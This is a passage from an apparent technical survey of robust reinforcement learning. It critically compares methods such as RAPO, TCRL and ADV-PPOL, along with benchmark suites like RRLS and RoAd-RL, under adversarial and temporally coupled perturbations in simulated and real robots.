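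In this approach, the steps of a disturbance are correlated because the model learned them together. But the limit only allows changes to the probabilities of disturbances that were already possible. If the wind in the training data never lasts longer than a few steps, no choice of P can produce wind that lasts for an episode. The limit also permits sudden reversals if they occur in the data, so an agent trained this way would have to be tested separately against a coupled attacker before anyone could call it robust to one.

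Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, describe their method, RAPO, as robust at the level of trajectories, but its limit applies to each step:

D_KL(p(·|s, a) ‖ p̂(·|s, a)) ≤ c for every state s and action a.

Here p̂ gives the normal transition probabilities and p the attacker's. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under p of the logarithm of p/p̂. Suppose two next states, worth 100 and 80, are equally likely. With c = 0.1, the attacker can raise the worse state's probability to about 0.72, which lowers the expected value from 90 to 85.6. Making the worse state certain would take a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69.

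This set is rectangular, so the attacker gets a fresh budget of c at every step. The divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so it can reach 1000c over 1000 steps. A single budget for the whole trajectory would make the attacker choose when to use it.

Searching over all permitted probabilities would be impractical. Kim and Sreenath use a known identity that replaces the search with a single number η:

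min over p of E_p[V] = max over η > 0 of [−(1/η) ln E_p̂[e^{−ηV}] − c/η],

where V is the value of the next state. The worst probabilities are proportional to p̂ · e^{−ηV}, so a larger η shifts more weight to bad outcomes. Instead of solving for η at every step, RAPO trains a network to predict it from the state and action.

In a deterministic simulator, this limit would permit no disturbance, because any other next state has infinite divergence from the only possible one. RAPO therefore draws next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. It gives more weight to simulators in which the agent expects low returns, within a second KL limit. In the pseudocode, the agent collects its experience in the ordinary simulator, and the adverse outcomes affect training only through the values it learns to predict. The agent learns these values as if the physics could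 switch between simulators at every step, as in the older robust MDPs.

In the harder of two tests, a quadrotor had to move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. Training covered loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable, and random forces and torques with twice the range used in training.

| Method | Crashes outside the training range | Error outside it (cm) | Error within it (cm) |
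|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst episodes) | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's lead outside the training range is large, and the errors may understate it because they exclude episodes that ended in a crash. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the rates presumably combine several sets of episodes. If RAPO flew only 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%.

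The Walker2d experiments varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values, but training included only changes of up to 20%. RAPO roughly matched PPO inside the training range and did better than all four comparison methods outside it. Removing either the network that predicts η or the reweighting of simulators made the agent less robust.

In both tests, as Kim and Sreenath point out, the physical parameters stayed fixed throughout each episode, although the quadrotor also faced random forces at each step. Good performance with a heavier load is encouraging for constant disturbances, but it doesn't show how the quadrotor would cope with a wind that an attacker gradually turns to make the load swing.

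### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A fixed budget can be too large in one place and too small in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. Strong perturbations on open ground teach it to recover, but the same perturbations on the bridge make crossing impossible, so it learns nothing. They therefore limit the damage an attack may do. For each state and action, the attack must satisfy

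Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst).

Q_normal is the best achievable return without an attack, Q_worst is the best achievable return under the strongest attack allowed, and Q_attack is the best return an agent could still achieve after fully adapting to the chosen attack. If Q_normal is 100 and Q_worst is −20, then at α = 0.6 Q_attack must be at least 52. At α = 1 the attack must not reduce the achievable return at all, and at α = 0 the limit disappears.

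The value of α also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. If the attack reaches the limit, an action's value is (1 − α)Q_worst + αQ_normal. A safer action is then better if its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss in normal conditions. This factor is 1.5 for α = 0.6 and about 0.43 for α = 0.3. In a small grid world with dangerous cells, ordinary robust value iteration produced a policy so cautious that it never went to the goal, while the policy with α = 0.3 reached it.

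For neural networks, nobody can compute the best policy under each attack, so Schott and colleagues substitute a slowly updated copy of the agent. A critic estimates this copy's return under perturbations of different sizes. At each step, the algorithm checks 40 sizes and finds the largest one at which the estimated return stays high enough. It then draws the perturbation's size at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it, so that the critic also learns about strong attacks. An existing one-step method chooses the perturbation's direction.

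Schott and colleagues tested the method against attacks on HalfCheetah's observations. They started from a trained SAC agent and continued training for 30 million steps, with three random seeds. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the whole range of attack sizes, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained against perturbations of one fixed size did well mainly at that size. Training with sizes drawn uniformly at random made agents more broadly robust, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 got higher returns at every attack size and without an attack. They tested only this robot and left attacks on its physics for future work.

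Although the limit takes the agent's whole future into account, it doesn't link one perturbation to the next. During training, the random draws even make the size jump from step to step. Schott and colleagues mention the time constraint of Zouitine and colleagues as another way to weaken an attacker, but object that it doesn't adapt to the agent's state. Their main comparisons don't include an attacker with a coupling bound.

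The two limits could be combined, but the attacker would have to plan further ahead. With ε̄ = ε/5, it needs five steps to reduce a full-strength perturbation to zero, so it would have to start weakening its attack before the agent reached the bridge. The critic that estimates whether an attack preserves enough return would also need the last perturbation as an input, as any coupled attacker does.

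## Keeping safety costs low under coupled attacks

A delivery robot that arrives late and one that runs into a pedestrian may earn the same return, although the second failure is far worse. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore measures safety separately. At each step the agent receives a reward and may also incur a cost, for example 1 whenever a robot is outside its safe area. The agent has to

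maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit.

The usual method is to penalize cost. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent maximizes J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where J(π) is the policy's reward, J_C(π) is its cost and d is the cost limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ tends to rise while the cost is over the limit and fall while it is under. Suppose the limit is 5, a fast policy has a reward of 1000 and a cost of 20, and a slow one has a reward of 800 and a cost of 3. The fast policy scores 1000 − 15λ and the slow one 800 + 2λ, so the agent switches to the slow one once λ passes 11.8. Because the slow policy's cost is under the limit, λ then falls until the fast policy scores higher again.

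*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) traces such oscillations to a delay in the multiplier, which adds up past violations while the policy keeps changing. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) multiplier also responds to the current cost and its rate of change. The agents below use PPO with this multiplier (PPOL) as their base algorithm.

### Why the attacker has two targets

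An attacker can lower the agent's return, as in earlier sections, or raise its cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) that these aims can conflict. They studied "tempting" tasks, in which some unsafe policies have a higher return than any safe one. If a safe policy's expected cost were below the limit, the agent could increase its return by occasionally following an unsafe policy and still stay within the limit. The best safe policy therefore has an expected cost exactly at the limit, so any attack that raises the cost makes the policy unsafe.

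The robots had two tasks. In Run, a robot earns reward for progress between two boundaries and incurs a cost for each step outside them or above a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for moving quickly around a circle but must stay within a strip narrower than the circle. The table shows results for an undefended car on Run, with 200-step episodes and a per-step budget of 0.05.

| Attack on observations | Return | Cost |
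|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.2 |
| Minimizes return | 497 | 0.0 |
| Maximizes cost | 625 | 184 |
| Maximizes return | 625 | 184 |

The attack that lowered the return left the car safe, presumably because a slower car keeps to the speed limit. The attack that raised the return was as dangerous as the attack designed to raise the safety cost, and an operator who watched only the return would not have noticed the danger.

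Liu, Guo and colleagues defended agents by training them under the cost-maximizing attack, a method they call ADV-PPOL(MC). In theory, a policy that stays within the cost limit under the strongest such attack is safe against every attack within the per-step budget, including every coupled one. In practice, the attacker follows the gradient of a learned cost critic, which only approximates the strongest attack. On Car-Circle, the defended agent's cost was 1.4 under this attack but 9.0 under the return-maximizing one, above the limit of 5. Without an attack, its return was also 40% lower than the undefended agent's.

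These attacks had no coupling bound, but the bound may offer little protection in such tasks. To push a circling robot out of its strip, an attacker can make the robot appear closer to the middle than it is. The error has to change sign as the robot moves from one side to the other. With ε̄ = ε/5, going from ε to −ε takes ten steps, so a coupled attacker can reverse the error in time if half a lap lasts longer than that.

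### TCRL's estimate of the worst-case cost

Xu and colleagues presented TCRL at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2026. It combines a pessimistic estimate of cost with two limits on the agent's rewards.

The cost estimate adapts WocaR-RL's pessimistic critic, so it needs no trained attacker. SAFER, an earlier method from *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (2023), also avoided attacks during training, because collecting data from an agent under attack can be expensive or too dangerous.

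TCRL defines the worst-case cost through the update

c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′),

where the maximum covers every action a′ that some false observation within ε of s′ could induce. The agent must keep the resulting estimate below the cost limit. The estimate takes no account of the coupling bound.

However, the formula for training the critic uses a minimum instead of the maximum. Suppose a robot would continue if its reading were correct, but false readings could make it brake, continue or speed up, with future costs of 2, 6 and 20. The maximum is 20, the cost under the worst attack, while the minimum is 2, less than the 6 the robot would incur with no attacker. A critic trained on the minimum therefore estimates future costs as if every later perturbation helped the agent stay safe. TCRL does take a maximum when it compares the critic's estimate with the limit, but this adds caution only for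 the current step.

The conference abstract by Xu and colleagues has the same mismatch as the full version, whose proof also uses the minimum. The proof shows that repeated updates converge, which is true with either a minimum or a maximum, so it does not reveal the error. The minimum probably comes from WocaR-RL, where Liang and colleagues use it correctly because the worst reward is the lowest. The full version also calls its estimate a lower bound on the worst-case cost, which again fits reward. For cost, taking the maximum over a slightly too large set of actions would give an upper bound. Checking the code would show whether the experiments used the printed training formula. If they did, the agents did not train against the worst-case cost.

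### Two limits on the pattern of rewards

Xu and colleagues base the other two parts of TCRL on the assumption that a coupled attacker learns the pattern in the agent's past rewards and uses it to plan stronger perturbations. They try to make this pattern harder to learn.

The first limit is on autocorrelation, the correlation between the reward at one step and the reward l steps earlier. TCRL adds up the absolute correlations over a window of w steps, giving nearby steps more weight, and keeps the sum below a threshold. This may work against smooth movement, because a robot's speed and position change little in one step, so its reward usually changes little too.

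The second limit concerns entropy. TCRL sorts the last w rewards into N bins of equal width and computes

H_t = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of rewards in bin i. Entropy is zero when all the rewards fall into one bin and highest when they spread evenly over the bins. The limit requires |H_t − H_{t−1}| to stay below a threshold.

This limits only how fast the entropy changes. Xu and colleagues say it keeps rewards unpredictable, but a robot that earns the same, perfectly predictable reward at every step has zero entropy throughout and meets the limit. The limit may also have little effect if the window is long. With 100 rewards in the window, each step replaces only one, so the entropy can change by at most 0.056 per step, while its full range with ten bins is 0 to 2.3.

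A coupled attacker doesn't have to learn any pattern in the rewards, because the coupling bound restricts only its perturbations. The attacker in the experiments doesn't learn one either. At each step it looks at the actions it could induce and picks the one with the lowest value of

Q_r − λQ_c,

where Q_r and Q_c are the agent's own estimates of future reward and cost, and λ is here a fixed weight below 1. Past rewards do not enter this choice. The experiments therefore cannot show whether hiding the pattern protects an agent from an attacker who looks for it.

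### Results on four tasks

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report that TCRL had a return of 709 ± 254 and a cost of 3.8 ± 6.5 under this coupled attack, averaged over 50 episodes and ten random seeds. ADV-PPOL(MC) had a return of 522 ± 375 and a cost of 25.3 ± 27.7, and the undefended agent had a return of 631 ± 234 and a cost of 75.4 ± 6.7. The abstract describes these as results for two tasks, Ball-Circle and Ball-Run, but the full version gives the same figures for Ball-Circle alone. The full version also adds two tasks with a car. The last column of the table below gives the cost under an uncoupled attack that only maximizes cost.

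| Task | Agent | Return, no attack | Return, coupled attack | Cost, coupled attack | Cost, uncoupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | Undefended | 808 | 631 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| | ADV-PPOL(MC) | 559 | 522 | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| | TCRL | 669 | 709 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | Undefended | 1132 | 1058 | 241.5 | 10.6 |
| | ADV-PPOL(MC) | 1008 | 962 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| | TCRL | 1032 | 1155 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
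| Car-Circle | Undefended | 175 | 151 | 2.7 | 25.6 |
| | ADV-PPOL(MC) | 154 | 116 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| | TCRL | 161 | 177 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | Undefended | 814 | 684 | 30.8 | 282 |
| | ADV-PPOL(MC) | 762 | 598 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | TCRL | 760 | 900 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Under coupled attack, TCRL has the highest return and the lowest cost on every task. Its cost is much lower than the other agents' on the two Ball tasks, but on Car-Circle all three agents in the table keep their costs below 3, and on Car-Run ADV-PPOL(MC) is also almost perfectly safe. Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190.77 times, but that figure compares it with an agent trained on random noise, whose cost on Car-Run was 34.5.

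The ranking reverses under the uncoupled attack, where ADV-PPOL(MC) is safer than TCRL on all four tasks. This is partly because ADV-PPOL(MC) trained against that attack. But TCRL's cost estimate is supposed to cover every attack within the per-step budget. If the cost limit is 5, as it was for Liu, Guo and colleagues, TCRL exceeds it on three of the four tasks.

TCRL's returns under coupled attack are also surprisingly high. The attack is meant to lower the return, yet TCRL earns more under attack than without it on every task. On three of the four tasks, the attacked TCRL agent earns more than any agent in the study does without an attack. Xu and colleagues explain that TCRL is cautious in normal conditions and that this caution helps it under attack. Caution could explain why an attack lowers the return only slightly, but it hardly explains a gain of 18% on Car-Run. More likely, the attacker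 chose its perturbations badly. It relies on the agent's own critics, so if TCRL's training makes those critics inaccurate, the attack becomes weaker without the agent becoming more robust. Training a new attacker from scratch against each finished agent, as Liang and colleagues did for GRAD, would test this.

The tests also leave out the return-maximizing attack, which Liu, Guo and colleagues had found especially dangerous. The coupled attacker has two aims that can conflict, so one that maximized only cost or only return might do more damage. None of the methods compared with TCRL was trained against coupled attacks. The comparison also omits GRAD, which would need a way to handle costs before it could be included.

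The differences in return on Ball-Circle are also uncertain. If the ± figures mostly reflect differences between the ten training runs, TCRL's lead of 188 over ADV-PPOL(MC) has a standard error of about 143. The difference in cost is clearer, at 21.5 with a standard error of about 9. Total cost can also mislead if episodes end early, because a robot that crashes after 20 steps has little time to accumulate cost. For this reason, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also reports violations per step, which Xu and colleagues do not.

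The Ball-Run figures need checking for another reason. Three of the costs match results that Liu, Guo and colleagues had already published for other robots, in both mean and standard deviation. One is TCRL's cost under coupled attack (1.56 ± 1.41), which matches a result for a four-legged robot. The other two are the undefended agent's cost without an attack (4.55 ± 6.58) and a cost from the ablation study (2.73 ± 5.27). Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence and may come from a copying error. Xu and colleagues don't explain them.

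### Which part of TCRL brings the gain?

Xu and colleagues also trained TCRL without its cost estimate, and then without its two reward limits. Each cell gives return and cost under coupled attacks.

| Task | Without cost estimate | Without reward limits | Full TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 699 / 17.5 | 588 / 0.0 | 709 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 1169 / 27.6 | 1066 / 2.7 | 1155 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 164 / 4.8 | 126 / 2.5 | 177 / 2.4 |
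| Car-Run | 862 / 20.5 | 745 / 0.0 | 900 / 0.2 |

Removing the cost estimate raised the cost on every task and changed the return only slightly. Removing the limits on reward lowered the return by 8% to 29%, while the cost stayed low. The cost estimate therefore seems to provide most of the safety, and the limits on reward seem to provide most of the extra return.

This does not confirm the explanation for the reward limits, since the attacker never used past rewards. The limits may simply make the agent less cautious. On Ball-Circle, for example, they raise both the return and the cost. Returns without an attack would help, because a similar gain there would mean the limits improve ordinary performance rather than robustness. Xu and colleagues removed both limits together, so the results don't show whether the agent needs both.

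Even without the cost estimate, TCRL is much safer than the undefended agent on the Ball tasks, with a cost of 17.5 versus 75.4 on Ball-Circle and 27.6 versus 241.5 on Ball-Run. The reward limits or the training data might explain this. The main text describes training on episodes under attack, but the pseudocode for collecting episodes includes no attacker. If TCRL trained under attack, that alone could have made it safer. Testing an ordinary PPOL agent trained on the same episodes, without the cost estimate or reward limits, would distinguish the two explanations.

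## Independent benchmarks and tests on real machines

The returns under attack reported so far were measured only against attackers that someone trained or designed. Each is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case return, and testing with a stronger attacker could lower that limit.

Rankings are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose agent A earns 3000 under its designers' strongest attacker and agent B earns 2500 under its own designers' strongest. Somebody else then trains better attackers that lower A's return to 1500 and B's to 2300. Both original figures were valid upper limits on worst-case return, but ranking the agents by them gave the wrong order. Designers have little reason to keep searching once their own attackers stop succeeding, so people who did not build a defense need to test it.

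A sound test of robustness to coupled perturbations would report at least the following:

- Returns at several values of the coupling bound, from ε̄ = 0 to ε̄ = 2ε, with each attack found at one value counted at every larger value as well.
- Returns under attackers trained from scratch against each agent, because an attack that exploits one agent's weakness may not harm another.
- Results for attackers from more than one training algorithm, preferably with more than one aim.
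- The number of simulated steps behind each agent, including the steps that trained its opponents, with equal totals for all methods.
- Returns under constant, coupled and uncoupled perturbations side by side, to show whether an agent relies on slow changes.

The evaluation of GRAD meets the second condition, but all its attackers were trained with PPO. The study of drifting physics included a check that its attackers had stopped improving, but they were all trained with TD3.

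### RRLS: constant physics and each method's own attacker

A shared test suite could supply the missing comparisons. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, six MuJoCo tasks in which one to three physical parameters can vary. The suite also includes the external forces used in RARL. Zouitine and Bertoin also led the study of drifting physics, so the suite is not an independent check on that work.

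They trained five kinds of agent on five of the tasks, with ten random seeds each, and tested them on a grid of physics settings, each held constant. The scores below use the earlier scale, on which plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Agent | Worst constant physics | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
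| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

RARL improved on TD3 in the worst conditions but did worse on average, while domain randomization had the best average. The worst-case ranking is uncertain because the published spreads for M2TD3 and domain randomization are both larger than 1. Domain randomization's worst-case score of 0.52 matches the one in the study of drifting physics, which used the same parameter ranges. The two papers may share these training runs.

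The suite's published test for changing disturbances is much weaker. RARL and NR-MDP agents each played ten episodes against the attacker they had trained with. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP earned about 10,990 and RARL −74. Zouitine and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the two methods, because the attackers have different powers. An agent trained against a weak attacker would look robust in such a test.

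RRLS doesn't limit how far the physical parameters can drift from one step to the next. Adding a limit L would be simple, because the software already lets an attacker set these parameters during an episode. It would only have to move each requested value to within L of the current one.

### RoAd-RL: filters against step-by-step attacks

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tests attacks on observations in Lunar Lander and a highway driving task. All three attacks use the policy's gradient. FGSM takes one gradient step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller ones, and JSMA changes only the most influential readings. Each attack computes a new perturbation at every time step independently of the previous one, so none is temporally coupled.

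The suite tests ordinary DQN (deep Q-network), PPO and SAC agents with no robust training. DQN learns the value of each available action. The defenses are seven filters that alter a reading before it reaches the policy. The suite measures the area under the curve of return against ε, for ε up to 0.05, and divides it by the result without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss.

A filter that averages the last three observations raised the SAC agent's score on the lander task under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On the highway task, where PGD had not harmed the SAC agent, the same filter lowered its score from 1.004 to 0.530. That drop contradicts the abstract's claim that such smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". Another filter, designed to detect attacks, lowered the DQN agent's lander score under FGSM from 0.793 to −2.018, a much larger drop than the attack itself had caused.

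Averaging also works poorly against coupled attacks. If a perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε, the average of three consecutive values has size ε/3, so the filter removes two thirds of it. Under a coupling bound of ε̄, the previous two perturbations differ from the current one by at most ε̄ and 2ε̄, so the average of all three differs from it by at most ε̄. With ε̄ = ε/5, a perturbation at full strength keeps at least 80% of its size, and a constant one passes through unchanged.

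Mohan and colleagues infer that their perturbations stay correlated over time because averaging worked better than taking the median. But they do not report the correlation, and averaging helps most against perturbations that change quickly. The PPO driving agent scores exactly 1.000 under every attack, with any filter or none. It may be choosing the same actions whatever it observes, in which case its score does not measure robustness.

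### ARB4WM: when the attack happens

Some agents choose actions using a world model, a learned internal model of how their environment changes. Agents in the Dreamer family turn each camera image into an internal state that also retains information from earlier images. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attack four such agents on 20 simulated tasks.

The attacks have five aims: to shift the policy's action probabilities, make its actions more random, lower the value it predicts, push its internal state away from the correct one, or create a conflict between what the world model predicts and what the image shows. Lowering the predicted value did the most damage in 32 of the 80 agent-task pairs, and making actions more random did in 28. Testing only one aim would therefore have missed the strongest attack in most pairs.

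The suite also varies which frames the attacker may change. The next table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, averaged over the five aims on four tasks. The score is the share of the highest possible return, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes.

| Frames attacked | Share of frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.71 |
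| Every second frame | 50% | 0.74 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.78 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.95 |

Three of these attacks change the same number of frames, and the early one does the most damage. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that linger in the agent's memory. A simpler cause may also contribute, since a robot that falls early has more time to lose reward than one that falls late. Clearing the agent's memory when the attack stops would help separate the two explanations.

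These schedules control when the attacker acts but don't limit how much its perturbation may change from one frame to the next. If the attacker acts every second frame, the perturbation can jump between zero and its full size, which would violate the usual coupling bound. Even when the attacker acts on every frame, it can reverse the perturbation each time.

ARB4WM's defenses are also filters, such as image compression and smoothing. They recovered part of the lost return, but less when the attacker accounted for the filter. RoAd-RL's attacks use only the policy's gradient, so its scores for defended agents may be too high.

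### RobustRLlib: persistent disturbances, but no coupled attacker

The newest suite, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing persistent disturbances. It includes 17 robust training methods and tests them alongside ordinary ones under 273 combinations of disturbance and severity. The available disturbances include a sensor offset that stays constant for an episode and others whose strength follows a ramp, a step or a sine wave.

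None of these schedules responds to the robot. The suite's adversarial attack on observations does, but it searches the whole ball of radius ε again at each step. It also works only on policies without memory, so it would have to be modified to test GRAD's recurrent agents.

On the main set of tasks, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for each task. A method's intended use did not reliably predict its strengths. For example, a version of ATLA combined with the 2020 penalty led under disturbed actions as well as under the disturbed observations it was designed for. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, even the strongest methods fell below half their normal score.

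The library does not include GRAD, the time-constrained agents, ARA-RL or the TCRL agents of Xu and colleagues. No independent group appears to have re-tested any of these defenses under temporally coupled attacks. The shared suites are recent, and the 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* notes that RRLS and a similar library, Robust-Gymnasium, still have limited adoption.

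### A slowly changing attack on a real quadruped

Robot experiments provide more direct evidence about slowly changing attacks. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation and in the laboratory. They call their attacks sequential, but the attacks also fit the definition of temporally coupled. At each step of 0.02 seconds, a perturbation may change by at most a tenth of its maximum, so ε̄ = ε/10. A full reversal takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds at the usual setting on Walker2d.

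The attacker is a neural network trained with PPO. It falsifies the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3° and sends the robot misleading commands of up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second. A penalty during training reduces sharp changes in the network's output when its input changes only slightly. Without such a penalty, learned attackers tended to switch between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

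The attacked controller came from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves, and had been trained with random disturbances. Both in simulation and on the real robot, an attack with orientation errors of up to 3° made it lose its balance on flat ground, but it stayed upright when Shi and colleagues limited the error to 2°. The 3° limit is realistic because the robot's ordinary orientation errors reached almost 3° while it walked on a flat indoor floor.

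They then continued training the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance that a learned attacker would replace the random disturbances. This attacker could also push on the robot's feet. New attackers trained against the improved controller failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. The extra training changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four terrains.

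The robot tests by Shi and colleagues are good physical evidence that training against slowly changing attacks can work. However, the researchers were testing their own method, with attackers trained by a single algorithm. They also did not vary the limit on how quickly attacks could change, or compare the improved controller with one trained against unrestricted attackers. The results therefore don't show whether the limit helped the robot improve.

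### How an attacker's aim and training change the verdict

The same study shows that a weak attacker can make a robot look safe. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker with the negative of the robot's reward, as most methods in earlier sections do, the attacker failed to topple the robot. It succeeded when they rewarded it for ending the episode, tilting and shaking the robot's body, and overloading the motors.

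According to the paper, penalties for walking badly could push the robot's reward below zero, while a fall brought the reward to zero. An attacker that only minimized reward therefore tended to keep the robot walking badly rather than make it fall. The problem is probably smaller on Walker2d, where an agent that falls loses the reward it would have earned later.

Another experiment used a simpler controller in simulation and pushes of up to 100 newtons (N) along each axis. Four standard tests with random pushes, one of which used constant pushes, never toppled the robot in 1000 trials, while the learned attacker toppled it every time. Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds to attack the robot with a joystick for five minutes each, and only three succeeded. Surviving many random pushes, even constant ones, is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker's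 well-chosen slow push.

Retraining the attacker after each change to the controller also helped. In one test, the robot learned to resist pushes toward one side but still fell when a new attacker pushed it toward the other. Another round of training against the new attacker made the robot more resistant to pushes toward either side.

### Steady forces and delays

Other tests involve persistent disturbances that do not adapt to the robot. Chen and colleagues used Isaac Lab, a detailed robot simulator, to delay the commands of a Unitree G1 humanoid by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of these episodes.

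In a second task, a Franka robot arm had to open a drawer, sometimes under altered conditions. Domain randomization and SPiDR, a method that penalizes actions whose safety is uncertain, both reached 99.6% of full performance. As with the safety-constrained agents, a high return did not mean the robot was safe. SPiDR stayed within a limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

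*ADAPT* (2026) describes a humanoid trained with external forces of up to 40 N. The robot's policy receives explicit feedback about the disturbance, while a comparison policy with the same network and training does not. In simulation, the feedback helped the robot compensate for forces of up to 60 N while following walking commands.

An operator pushed the real humanoid's torso and shoulder while it stood still. In another test, the robot carried weights of 1 to 4 kg on one hand. The heaviest exerts a force of about 39 N, close to the largest force used in training. A constant weight resembles an action attack with ε̄ = 0. The operator's pushes had no set limit on how quickly they could change. Neither test included a search for the slowly changing force that would be hardest for the robot to resist.
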